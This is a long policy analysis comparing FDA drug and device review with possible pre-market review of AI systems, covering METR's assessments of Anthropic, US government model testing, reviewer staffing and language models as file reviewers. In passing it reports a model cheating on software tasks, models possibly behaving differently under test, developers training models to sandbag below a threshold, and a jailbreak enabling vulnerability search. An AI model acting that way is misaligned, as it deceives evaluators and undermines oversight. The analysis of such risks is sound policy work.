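The main reason is that the FDA often repeated the private reviewers' work. It conceded in a 2018 plan that rereading these files "has been routine for many types of devices". FDA staff, unlike outside reviewers, could look up confidential records of how earlier devices had performed and ask experienced colleagues for help. The law had also let outside reviewers handle some devices that were too complex for them. A company that paid for a private review might therefore go through a second one at the FDA and lose the time it had hoped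 to save.

Trust suffered further in August 2021, when the FDA withdrew one organisation's accreditation. Miller and colleagues report that the organisation had misrepresented the identity, qualifications and signature of the person who made its final decisions.

The results since then are in the FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*.

| | FY 2023 | FY 2024 | FY 2025 | FY 2026, first half |
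|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files with a final outcome | 77 | 67 | 61 | 28 |
| Outside reviewer recommended clearance | 77 | 67 | 61 | 28 |
| FDA cleared the device | 64 | 60 | 51 | 28 |
| FDA refused | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Withdrawn, deleted or other | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Average days with the outside reviewer before reaching the FDA | 102 | 96 | 74 | 83 |
| Average days of FDA review | 31 | 29 | 41 | 17 |

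Outside reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 devices. This could be a sign of lax review, but it could also be because reviewers can send questions back to a company until its file is good enough. A company that can't answer them may drop its application before the FDA sees it, and the published figures would then leave out the weak applications that reviewers stopped.

The FDA refused 9 of the 212 devices on which it made a decision, or 4 percent, and it asked for more information 64 times, about once for every four files it received. In each case, a private reviewer had already judged the file good enough for clearance. A refusal means that the device was not equivalent to its predicate, which doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. But if the private reviewer's decision had been final, as it is in Europe, all nine could have gone on sale.

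The 2018 plan also included a less laborious way to supervise private reviewers than rereading every file. The FDA would reread all of a new reviewer's first files. Once enough of them matched what its own staff would have written, it would accept the next few without rereading them and then audit one. Audits would become less frequent as the reviewer kept passing, but after a bad result the FDA would go back to rereading everything. The agency aimed to have at least 85 percent of files go through without substantive rereading by the end of fiscal year 2021. Requests for information are not quite the same as substantive rereading, but their frequency since 2022 suggests that the program has had trouble keeping to that standard.

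The European Commission could use the same method for AI systems whose files it assigns to notified bodies. For other systems, the national authority that designated the notified body would have to reread the files.

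## What have reviews of AI systems found so far?

The EU's rules for high-risk AI don't apply yet, but outsiders have begun to review the most capable general-purpose models. In 2026 a non-profit spent eleven weeks checking one developer's account of its own risks, and the US government tested unreleased models and restricted access to two new releases. Neither effort worked much like the review of a drug application, and there are reasons to doubt that these models could be reviewed that way.

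### What drug approval takes for granted

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), co-written by Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard professor behind the studies of FDA deadlines, considers whether drug-style approval would suit AI. It describes such approval as combining the power to require a company to test its product with the power to decide, based on the results, whether the company may proceed. Companies run better tests because they need the regulator's consent, and the regulator can justify a refusal because it has the results. A company with other drugs in development also has a reason to behave well, since it will soon face the same agency again.

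Review depends on knowing what the product is, which drug reviewers seldom have to think about. A molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, so the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients and apply what it learns to the next one. An AI system may change every few weeks. Its developer can train it further or a customer can connect it to new tools, and either change can alter the risk. If someone reports in March that a program that ranks job applicants treats women unfairly, a reviewer in June has to find out whether the current version still does. Under internal control, the developer also decides whether a change is big enough to require a new assessment.

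A drug also has a stated use. The FDA weighs the heart drug's benefits and risks for people with a particular heart condition, whereas a general-purpose model may draft advertisements in one office and summarise medical notes in another. The company using the model often did not build it. Regulators might therefore want to approve that company's use of the model as well, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that the company may lack the expertise, money and inside information to test the model properly.

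Drug reviewers also know roughly what can go wrong. Many drugs put a heavy load on the liver, and researchers have spent decades working out how to measure and predict the damage. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell borrow the economist Frank Knight's idea of situations in which people can list the possible events but can't put probabilities on them, and add that even the list may be incomplete. A common way to look for dangers is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to regulators' stress tests of banks. Testers can only try what they have thought of, and before the 2008 financial crisis the stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

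This objection is strongest for general-purpose models, which the two researchers had in mind, and much weaker for the ranking program. Anyone who knows employment law could list most of the harms such a program could cause. Most of the harms from a camera system that misidentifies people are also familiar, so drug-style review should suit these narrower systems better than it suits a chatbot.

When testers do know what to look for, rare failures are easier to find in AI models than in drugs. A trial of 3,000 people will usually miss a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000, whereas an evaluator who runs 30,000 tests on a model has a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that rare. But this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A patient's liver doesn't respond differently to a drug because it is in a trial, but Carpenter and Ezell cite research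 suggesting that training might lead advanced models to behave well under test and differently afterwards. If a model does that, running more tests of the same kind will make the reviewer more confident without making the verdict more accurate.

METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A developer that counted those tasks as solved would put a false score in its technical file without making up any data.

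The FDA also knows which trials exist. A company must register a drug with the agency before testing it on people, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians all see part of the work. An AI developer can run a test in private and not disclose the result. US regulators watch banks even more closely than drug companies. They collect hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter, and government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Nobody has comparable information about AI developers. Carpenter and Ezell see a partial substitute, because training a leading model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice it. That would reveal that a model existed, but not how it had performed in its tests.

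Even drug regulators see less evidence than the theory assumes. Companies promised the FDA 85 follow-up studies for the drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet, mainly because rigorous testing is difficult to enforce and there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't think either obstacle is permanent. The US drug law of 1906 let the government remove products from sale but not stop most of them in advance, and the government began reviewing drugs before sale only in the 1930s, after pharmacology and statistics had improved. Carpenter and Ezell concede that if AI regulation matures at that pace, the world might not easily recover from the worst failures along the way.

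### Which risks do the usual tests measure?

Much of the test evidence that developers publish consists of benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of questions. Reviewers can easily check these scores and compare them across models, but the scores may not be relevant to the risks the law is meant to address.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the characteristics that developers of the most capable models should evaluate. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sets out 13 capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and 9 tendencies, such as discriminating or making things up. The researchers had a language model sort the 194,955 questions in six public benchmarks by what each one tested. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check the model's sorting.

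On average, the benchmarks devoted 61.6 percent of their questions related to the code to the tendency to make things up and 31.2 percent to unreliable performance, leaving about 7 percent for the other 20 items. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself, or carry out AI research on its own.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of this. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplies 59 percent of the total. The researchers left out tests of coding skill, and their six benchmarks don't include the SecureBio biology tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have both used. An exam could hardly measure whether a model can copy itself to another computer, because testing that requires a task in which the model has to act. Some developers run tests of that sort. Anthropic, for instance, has its own set for AI research ability. So a score of zero here means that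 the popular public benchmarks don't measure these dangers, but a developer may still have evidence about them.

The language model may also have sorted some questions wrongly. BBQ, a benchmark on social bias, accounts for 58,492 of the questions, or 30 percent, yet the two leading categories take up so much of the total that few questions are left for discrimination. The model probably put many of the BBQ questions in another category or judged them irrelevant. Such errors affect the exact percentages more than the main finding, because a question about stereotypes is unlikely to be a test of self-replication.

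Reviewers could use a simpler version of the method on any file. They would list each risk that the law names, write down which tests in the file are relevant to it, and look for risks with none. The file for a general-purpose model with excellent scores on all six benchmarks would have at least three such gaps. If the developer of the ranking program filled the testing section with the underlying language model's exam scores, the reviewer would see that no test covered unequal treatment of applicants and could ask for one. The check would probably take no more than an afternoon, and it requires no access to the model.

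### An outside reader at Anthropic

Some developers now publish long reports on the dangers of their own models. Anthropic's second, from August 2026, is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on its security implications. Anthropic disclosed in the report that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. An outside reader could not have found the gap in the company's documents before the company knew about it.

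METR has reviewed several of these reports. In March 2026 it examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared an unredacted copy, and METR read versions from 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the later version generally presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in some places.

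In May METR published its review of a section on the risk that models could take over the work of improving AI. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and handed over a draft of its own internal review. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated. This is close to what happens when the FDA sends a company a request for information and the company amends its application. It also shows that an outside reader with no legal powers can get a developer to change a file, at least when the developer has invited the review.

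| Subject of METR's review | What METR could see | What the public lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Unredacted report and other materials | Passages whose removal METR described |
| Automated research, February report (May 2026) | Answers to its questions, a draft internal review | No specific redactions, but much of the evidence was never public |
| AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (February to March 2026) | Information from four developers over one month | Nothing important beyond what METR noted |
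| Speed of AI research at Anthropic (November 2026) | Private version of the August report, internal data, interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The pilot with four developers, in the third row, comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

The November assessment took much more work than reading a report. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

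At forty hours a week, that comes to about 1,100 hours. The FDA spends about seven times as many on a new drug application. But METR examined a single question, and may well have examined it as thoroughly as a drug reviewer would, while an FDA team has to cover everything from animal studies to factory records.

METR examined whether AI had sped up Anthropic's work on its own models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving them on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmark results, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. So even a team with extensive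 access could not narrow the answer much. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but called that guess substantially uncertain.

The most useful result for judging technical files came from comparing the public and private versions of one report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR could read, was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers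 more than "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than METR's own margin of error. The public sentence may have been literally true, but it left out the doubt. A reader of the public report would think Anthropic had measured the speed-up and found it safely below two, while the company's own staff considered it plausible that they had passed two. Even a careful reading of the public report would not have revealed this doubt. Drug reviewers have the same trouble with summary tables.

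The doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind, because Anthropic had the same data and may already have been moving toward that conclusion.

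In return for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, but it kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with such a disclosure. METR could share its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

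That reason is hard to dismiss. Evidence of how a company speeds up its research would almost inevitably show others how to do the same, and a safety group has little interest in spreading it. The nature of the question could also explain why Anthropic removed so much more in November than in the spring. But METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the redactions prevent anyone outside Anthropic from checking METR's. European drug regulators would have a second team to catch a mistake. A second group could check METR's interpretation under the same confidentiality terms without revealing anything to competitors.

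METR also has no power to stop a model, and it can examine only what a developer lets it see. The same is true of some public bodies. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. A drug company can't opt out of FDA review. Reviewers who need a developer's permission may also hesitate to write something that would lose them access next time.

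### Pre-release testing in Washington

The US government had been testing models for some time before it restricted any. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models. CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department. The document also announces new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release and allow work in classified settings.

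Developers frequently give the center versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is a sensible way to learn what the model could do if misused, because testers don't have to spend time getting past its refusals. It doesn't help them find weaknesses in the safeguards, so a full review would also have to test the released version.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a more formal process. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed that threshold. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order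 may not be read as creating a mandatory licence or permit requirement.

This is much narrower than drug review. The benchmark covers cyberattacks, so a model that was poor at hacking but alarmingly good at biology would not reach the threshold. The 30-day limit applies to access, and the order does not provide for a government verdict.

Within two weeks the government had gone well beyond the order. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, while continuing to offer Claude Mythos, the same model without the safeguards, to trusted organisations. On 12 June the government barred people who were not US citizens from using either model. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety, the government apparently acted because Amazon had discovered a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that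 let Fable search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic claimed to have tested the model with government officials beforehand and to have received assurances that it was safe. If so, the officials missed a jailbreak that another company knew about by the third day after release, which looks like a reviewer's error. However, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that it gave attackers no more help than other publicly available models did. If that is right, the officials' first verdict was correct and the ban was an overreaction. The government has not published what the officials tested or what standard they applied, so outsiders cannot judge between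 the two explanations. Cato also complains that the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report from an expert evaluation.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government wanted to approve access customer by customer. The stated concern was again security. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, and both companies asked for consistent rules.

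None of this was officially licensing, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and Cato calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Even though Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, it thinks the FDA does better on this point. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and a company can find out why it was turned down and contest the decision, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

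The government finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not released the document by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

There is a decent argument for keeping the benchmark secret. Developers who knew the questions could train their models on the answers, or train them to do badly so they stay under the threshold, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help criminals. This argument doesn't apply to the general criteria. Drug companies know what the FDA expects from a trial, and the trials are still useful.

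The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on a different weakness, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. This would give the US a second reviewer with access to the classified material, which METR's arrangement with Anthropic lacks.

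Meanwhile, the center that did the earlier testing has been weakening. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. At the FDA's average cost, $10 million would pay for about eleven reviews of new drugs. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its acting head also runs its parent institute. Its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that politics will shape the center's findings, while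 others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Its 40 or more evaluations may be the best record of what reviewers find in advanced AI models before release. An annual count of the problems testers raised, and how many developers fixed before release, would give outsiders a first idea of whether the testing works without teaching anyone how to hack.

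## How many reviewers would AI conformity assessment need, and can software reduce the number?

An agency can estimate how many reviewers it needs by dividing the hours of work that arrive in a year by the hours each person can give to it:

reviewers = files per year × hours per file ÷ (productive hours per person × target workload)

Productive hours are what remains of a working year after leave, training, meetings and administration. A full-time year has 2,080 paid hours, and a reasonable guess is that 1,300 of them are productive. The target workload is the share of productive hours that managers plan to fill. At 80 percent, each reviewer can take on 1,040 hours of file review a year, leaving 260 hours for resubmissions and sudden rushes.

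Suppose reviewers across the EU receive 1,000 AI files a year. The work would require about 19 people at 20 hours per file, or about 192 at 200 hours per file. These inputs are illustrative, but 20 hours is close to a published estimate of up to two and a half days per assessment, which *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites from a 2021 European Commission document.

A reviewer with two and a half days has about two hours for each of the nine parts of the technical file. That is enough time to read a short file and notice a missing section, but not to rerun the developer's tests, send questions, and study the answers. Patent examiners, who work with similar amounts of time, grant weaker patents when they have fewer hours, so each extra hour probably matters in a 20-hour review.

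The number of files is even less certain. It depends on how many biometric systems companies launch and how many developers use harmonised standards to avoid outside assessment. The EU database of high-risk systems will help with the count only once the rules apply and developers have registered. In the formula, 3,000 files instead of 1,000 would triple the staff needed.

### Hours per file in drug and device review

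European drug regulators have measured how many hours their reviews take, but they disagree about the result. In the 2023 negotiations over the fees that companies pay to EMA, Austria reported that a generic drug took EMA's own staff 272 hours on average and the national authorities another 507 (Council of the EU, *Written contributions from delegations*). Austria wanted higher payments for national authorities, so it had a reason to prefer a high number. The Commission's model had used 401 hours for the national share. The total is therefore between 670 and 780 hours, for a file that contains no large trials.

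If staff in the FDA office that evaluates devices did nothing else, they would have about 75 hours for each device submission. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a study of audit staff, use a 2018 document to put the office at about 1,200 people. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* reports more than 21,000 device submissions in fiscal year 2025. The estimate is very rough because the years don't match, the office also monitors devices already on sale, and fewer than 5,000 of the submissions were 510(k)s or other substantial applications. The large applications must take far more than 75 hours and the small ones far less.

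| File | Hours per file | Reviewers for 1,000 files a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI system, published estimate | 20 | 19 |
| Average device submission to the FDA, very rough | 75 | 72 |
| AI system, illustrative | 200 | 192 |
| Generic drug in the EU, Austria's figures | 780 | 750 |
| METR's study of one question at Anthropic | 1,100 | 1,058 |
| New drug at the FDA | 7,849 | 7,547 |

Software that ranks job applicants needs less review time than a new drug, since it has no factory, animal studies or five-year trials to review. But under the published estimate, an AI system would get only about a fortieth of the time that European regulators give a generic drug. A reviewer could hardly do any testing in that time.

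The official survey of European notified bodies gives no comparable figure, because it counts months instead of hours.

### What the fees pay for

The figures below are the FDA's fees for each route in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. They come from its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* and *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. De Novo is the route for a new kind of device that has no predicate but doesn't carry the highest risk.

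| Application | Standard fee | Fee for a small business |
|---|---|---|
| New drug with clinical data | $4,600,753 | Waiver possible for a first application |
| High-risk device, full application | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| De Novo device | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| 510(k) device | $28,653 | $7,163 |

FDA fees are not a reliable guide to the hours a review takes. The agency sets them by weighing its resources against the number of applications it expects, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The drug fee is about five times the $890,000 of staff time that an average new drug takes, because it also helps to pay for the rest of the program. Device fees are fixed percentages of the fee for a full application, however long the FDA spends on the review. In both 2026 and 2027, the fee was 4.5 percent of that amount for a 510(k) and 30 percent for a De Novo request.

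For AI, Marino and colleagues cite a separate estimate of €7,500 per assessment. If that covers 20 hours, the rate is €375 an hour, and a 200-hour review would cost €75,000. A large company could easily pay this, but a start-up with one product might not be able to. The FDA charges small device makers a quarter of the standard fee, so somebody else pays for the rest of the review.

Fees also have to cover the training of new assessors. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)721* (2022) proposed that a company pay €865,200 for an application for a new active substance, with €272,200 of it going to the lead assessor's national authority. Austria objected that payments based on the hours spent on each file leave out the cost of training. It argued that new recruits bring in little money in their first year because they mostly shadow colleagues.

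Turnover and training time also affect the staffing formula. If one reviewer in twelve leaves every year, about the rate among FDA medical officers in 2001, and each replacement contributes nothing for a year, the number of reviewers needed in the example rises from 192 to 210. That doesn't include the time colleagues spend training the replacements.

### Why an agency needs spare time

Reviewers need spare time because files arrive unevenly, though a finance ministry may see an 80 percent workload as wasteful. Only 35 percent of the drug applications that companies submitted to EMA in 2023 arrived on the announced date. When two files arrive in the same week, one has to wait. Reviewers can't save unused time for a later rush, but those with some free time can catch up in the next quiet spell. Reviewers who are busy 95 percent of the time have almost no quiet spells.

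The simplest model of a queue puts numbers on this. Files arrive at random, one reviewer takes them one at a time, and the reviews vary a lot in length around an average. The average wait before a review starts is then

wait = length of a review × workload ÷ (1 − workload)

A reviewer with 25 productive hours a week takes eight weeks to complete a 200-hour review. At 80 percent workload, the formula gives a wait of 8 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 32 weeks. The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to ten reviewers who share one queue, so the next file goes to whoever is free.

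| Workload | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 weeks | Less than a day |
| 80% | 32 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| 90% | 72 weeks | 5.3 weeks |
| 95% | 152 weeks | 13 weeks |

Real waits would be shorter than these, because reviewers can work on several files at once and review times vary less than in the model. If every review took exactly eight weeks, the single reviewer's waits would halve, but they would still rise steeply as the reviewer neared full capacity. Raising the workload from 90 to 95 percent of capacity gets about 6 percent more work from the same people and roughly doubles the queue.

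The gap between the two columns shows a drawback of the EU's codes, which limit each notified body to particular kinds of AI. If a body has ten reviewers who can all read any file, they can work at 80 percent of capacity while companies wait less than two weeks. If it has ten specialists with separate queues, companies wait for months with the same workload. An agency could shorten the wait somewhat by training each reviewer in two kinds of system.

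A rush of files before a deadline is worse than random arrival. Suppose the year's 1,000 files all arrive in the three months before 2 December 2027, and none come afterwards. At 200 hours per file, the 192 reviewers working at full capacity could finish about 310 by the deadline. They would need over six more months to clear the rest. The backlog in medical device certificates built up in much the same way.

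### Staff in other dangerous industries

Stein and colleagues tried to estimate how many people a government would need to audit advanced AI by looking at who audits other risky industries. They counted the staff that public bodies devote to auditing in nine regimes, nearly all of them American, and scaled each count to the revenue of the US advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion.

| US audit regime | Public audit staff | Staff scaled to AI revenue | Technical specialists |
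|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft safety | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

They concluded from this that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU may need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. I put little weight on the scaled column.

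The nuclear figure comes from about 36 people overseeing a cybersecurity market worth roughly half a billion dollars, so a small error in either number changes the estimate by hundreds of auditors. Revenue is also a strange basis for the estimate, as Stein and colleagues partly concede. If AI revenue quadruples, so does the estimated number of auditors, even if companies release the same number of models.

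The low count for company accounts is more useful. Private firms audit those accounts, so the government office that oversees them can be tiny. The EU has made a similar choice for AI by relying on notified bodies. Its national authorities may therefore need only a modest number of reviewers before products go on sale, provided the notified bodies can hire enough of their own.

The AI Office has less help, because it supervises general-purpose models directly, and the unit that evaluates them had only 36 staff in August 2026. Stein and colleagues also estimated the time needed for each part of an audit of one such model. If the risks are high, their estimates for judging evidence that others have collected add up to between 700 and 3,800 hours. That range is too wide, because it sums all the low estimates and all the high ones. If 30 models a year needed review and all 36 people did nothing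 else, each model would get about 1,250 hours.

So the unit could plausibly read what developers send it, but it could not do much testing of its own. For expert red teaming alone, Stein and colleagues allow 10 to 100 people for a month, which is about 1,600 hours per model at the low end.

The government institutes that test models are in a similar or better position, depending on the country. At the FDA's average cost per employee, the US center's budget would employ about 42 people if it spent nothing on computing, and the British institute's budget would employ about eight times as many. National authorities in the EU are harder to assess because several member states had not appointed any by June 2026.

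### Hiring people whom developers also want

Stein and colleagues compared average pay on two job sites in 2024. Deep learning engineers earned $150,000 to $182,000, medical software engineers $130,000 to $171,000, aircraft engineers $113,000 to $128,000, and financial accountants $85,000 to $95,000. By those figures, deep learning engineers earn only 6 to 15 percent more than medical software engineers, whom the FDA already has to compete for. But the people who know best how a leading model can fail mostly work for the few companies that build one, and those companies can pay them far more than these averages.

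The number of reviewers is limited by the supply of qualified people as well as by money. Marino and colleagues wanted experts on the AI Act to mark their test files, but found that very few people had the expertise, willingness and time. They widened the search to anyone with legal training and recruited six law students, law graduates and lawyers who listed regulation as a specialty. If a university project has trouble finding six specialists in the Act, the EU's notified bodies will struggle to find a couple of hundred people who know both the law and the technology.

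The EU's network of national drug agencies is rich and long-established, but in December 2024 EMA's board heard that it still had too few assessors for EU-wide drug reviews, despite several initiatives to fix the problem. Austria had warned that small agencies might lose their best experts if lower fees left them without suitable work.

When reviewers leave for a developer, the agency loses their labor and the developer learns which questions reviewers ask and which they tend to skip. A reviewer who hopes for such a job may also go easy on a future employer. But banning these moves would discourage good candidates from joining the agency, and people who have worked at a developer often make the best reviewers. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies whom an agency can call on in a rush. This would help with the queue, although experts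 from companies bring conflicts of interest.

### Language models as readers

If people are scarce, software could do some of the reading. *AIReg-Bench* tests whether language models can judge an AI system's technical file as lawyers do. Almost no real files are public, so Marino and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, invent them. It described high-risk systems for eight uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. For every system, it wrote excerpts that each covered one of five requirements in the Act, such as risk management, data quality or human oversight. The researchers told the model to make a third of the 120 excerpts compliant and to write a specific breach into each of the rest.

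Three of the six legal experts scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to comply. They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. Ten language models then did the same scoring with nearly the same instructions.

The experts agreed with each other only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one habitually strict and the other habitually lenient, and leaving them out raises the figure to 0.786. In the worst case, three experts scored a credit-scoring system's risk management 1, 5 and 5. So whether a file passes could depend on who reads it, and spending more hours on each file wouldn't necessarily change that.

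The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.863 on a related measure of agreement with the experts' median score, and was within one point of that median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. This doesn't mean it was a better judge than the experts, because a median of three scores smooths out individual quirks and so is easier to agree with than any single expert is. A fairer comparison would measure how well each expert agrees with the median of the others.

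The agreement score also hides something that matters more for safety, which is the direction of the errors.

| Model | Agreement with the experts' median | Average difference from the experts (positive = more lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts almost equally well, but GPT-4o leaned towards finding compliance and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards finding noncompliance. The most lenient model, o3 mini, scored 54.2 percent of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7 percent below it. Reviewers waste time on false alarms if a model is too strict, but a lenient model lets bad files through. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but worse on the other measures.

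All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones are much more capable in general and may well agree with the experts more closely. But the excerpts and the experts' scores are public, so the answers could be in a newer model's training data. And on a question where the experts split 1, 5 and 5, there is no clear answer to agree with.

### What invented excerpts can't test

A model wrote each excerpt in the benchmark from a description of the breach it should contain, so every flaw is visible in the text. In a real file the worst problems may be in what the developer left out, or in test results that look fine but are false. A reviewer checking only the text would not have caught the manipulated animal data in the Zolgensma application. The benchmark's experts were also lawyers judging whether a described process meets a legal article, so their scores don't show whether anyone could spot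 a badly designed test.

The benchmark's excerpts are short, and each deals with one requirement. A real reviewer has to notice, for example, that the provider promises human oversight of every rejection in the risk section but describes automatic rejections in the design section. Compliance professionals told the researchers that real assessments often involve a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators, which the benchmark reduces to a single answer.

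The researchers know which excerpts they steered towards a breach, so their data come close to a planted-error experiment. Of the 360 scores that the experts gave, 154 were a 4 or a 5, meaning probable compliance. Only 120 scores were for excerpts steered towards compliance, so at least 34 of the other 240 scores, or 14 percent, rated an excerpt with an intended breach as probably compliant. The model that wrote the excerpts may have failed to include some of the intended breaches. The researchers could check the excerpts by hand to settle this, which would also give a detection rate for the experts and for every model.

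### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA has gone further than any AI regulator in giving reviewers a language model. In 2025 it launched Elsa, an assistant for all its staff that handles support tasks such as writing and summarising reports (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). In December 2025 the agency also announced plans to use agentic AI, which carries out several steps by itself, to support premarket reviews, inspections and administrative work.

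It is much less clear how well Elsa does the job. The FDA appears not to have published Elsa's error rate, the hours it saves per file, or any comparison of reviews done with and without it. The available numbers measure adoption. The Bipartisan Policy Center found that the FDA's reported uses of AI rose by 148 percent between 2024 and 2025, but its count includes uses whether or not they work.

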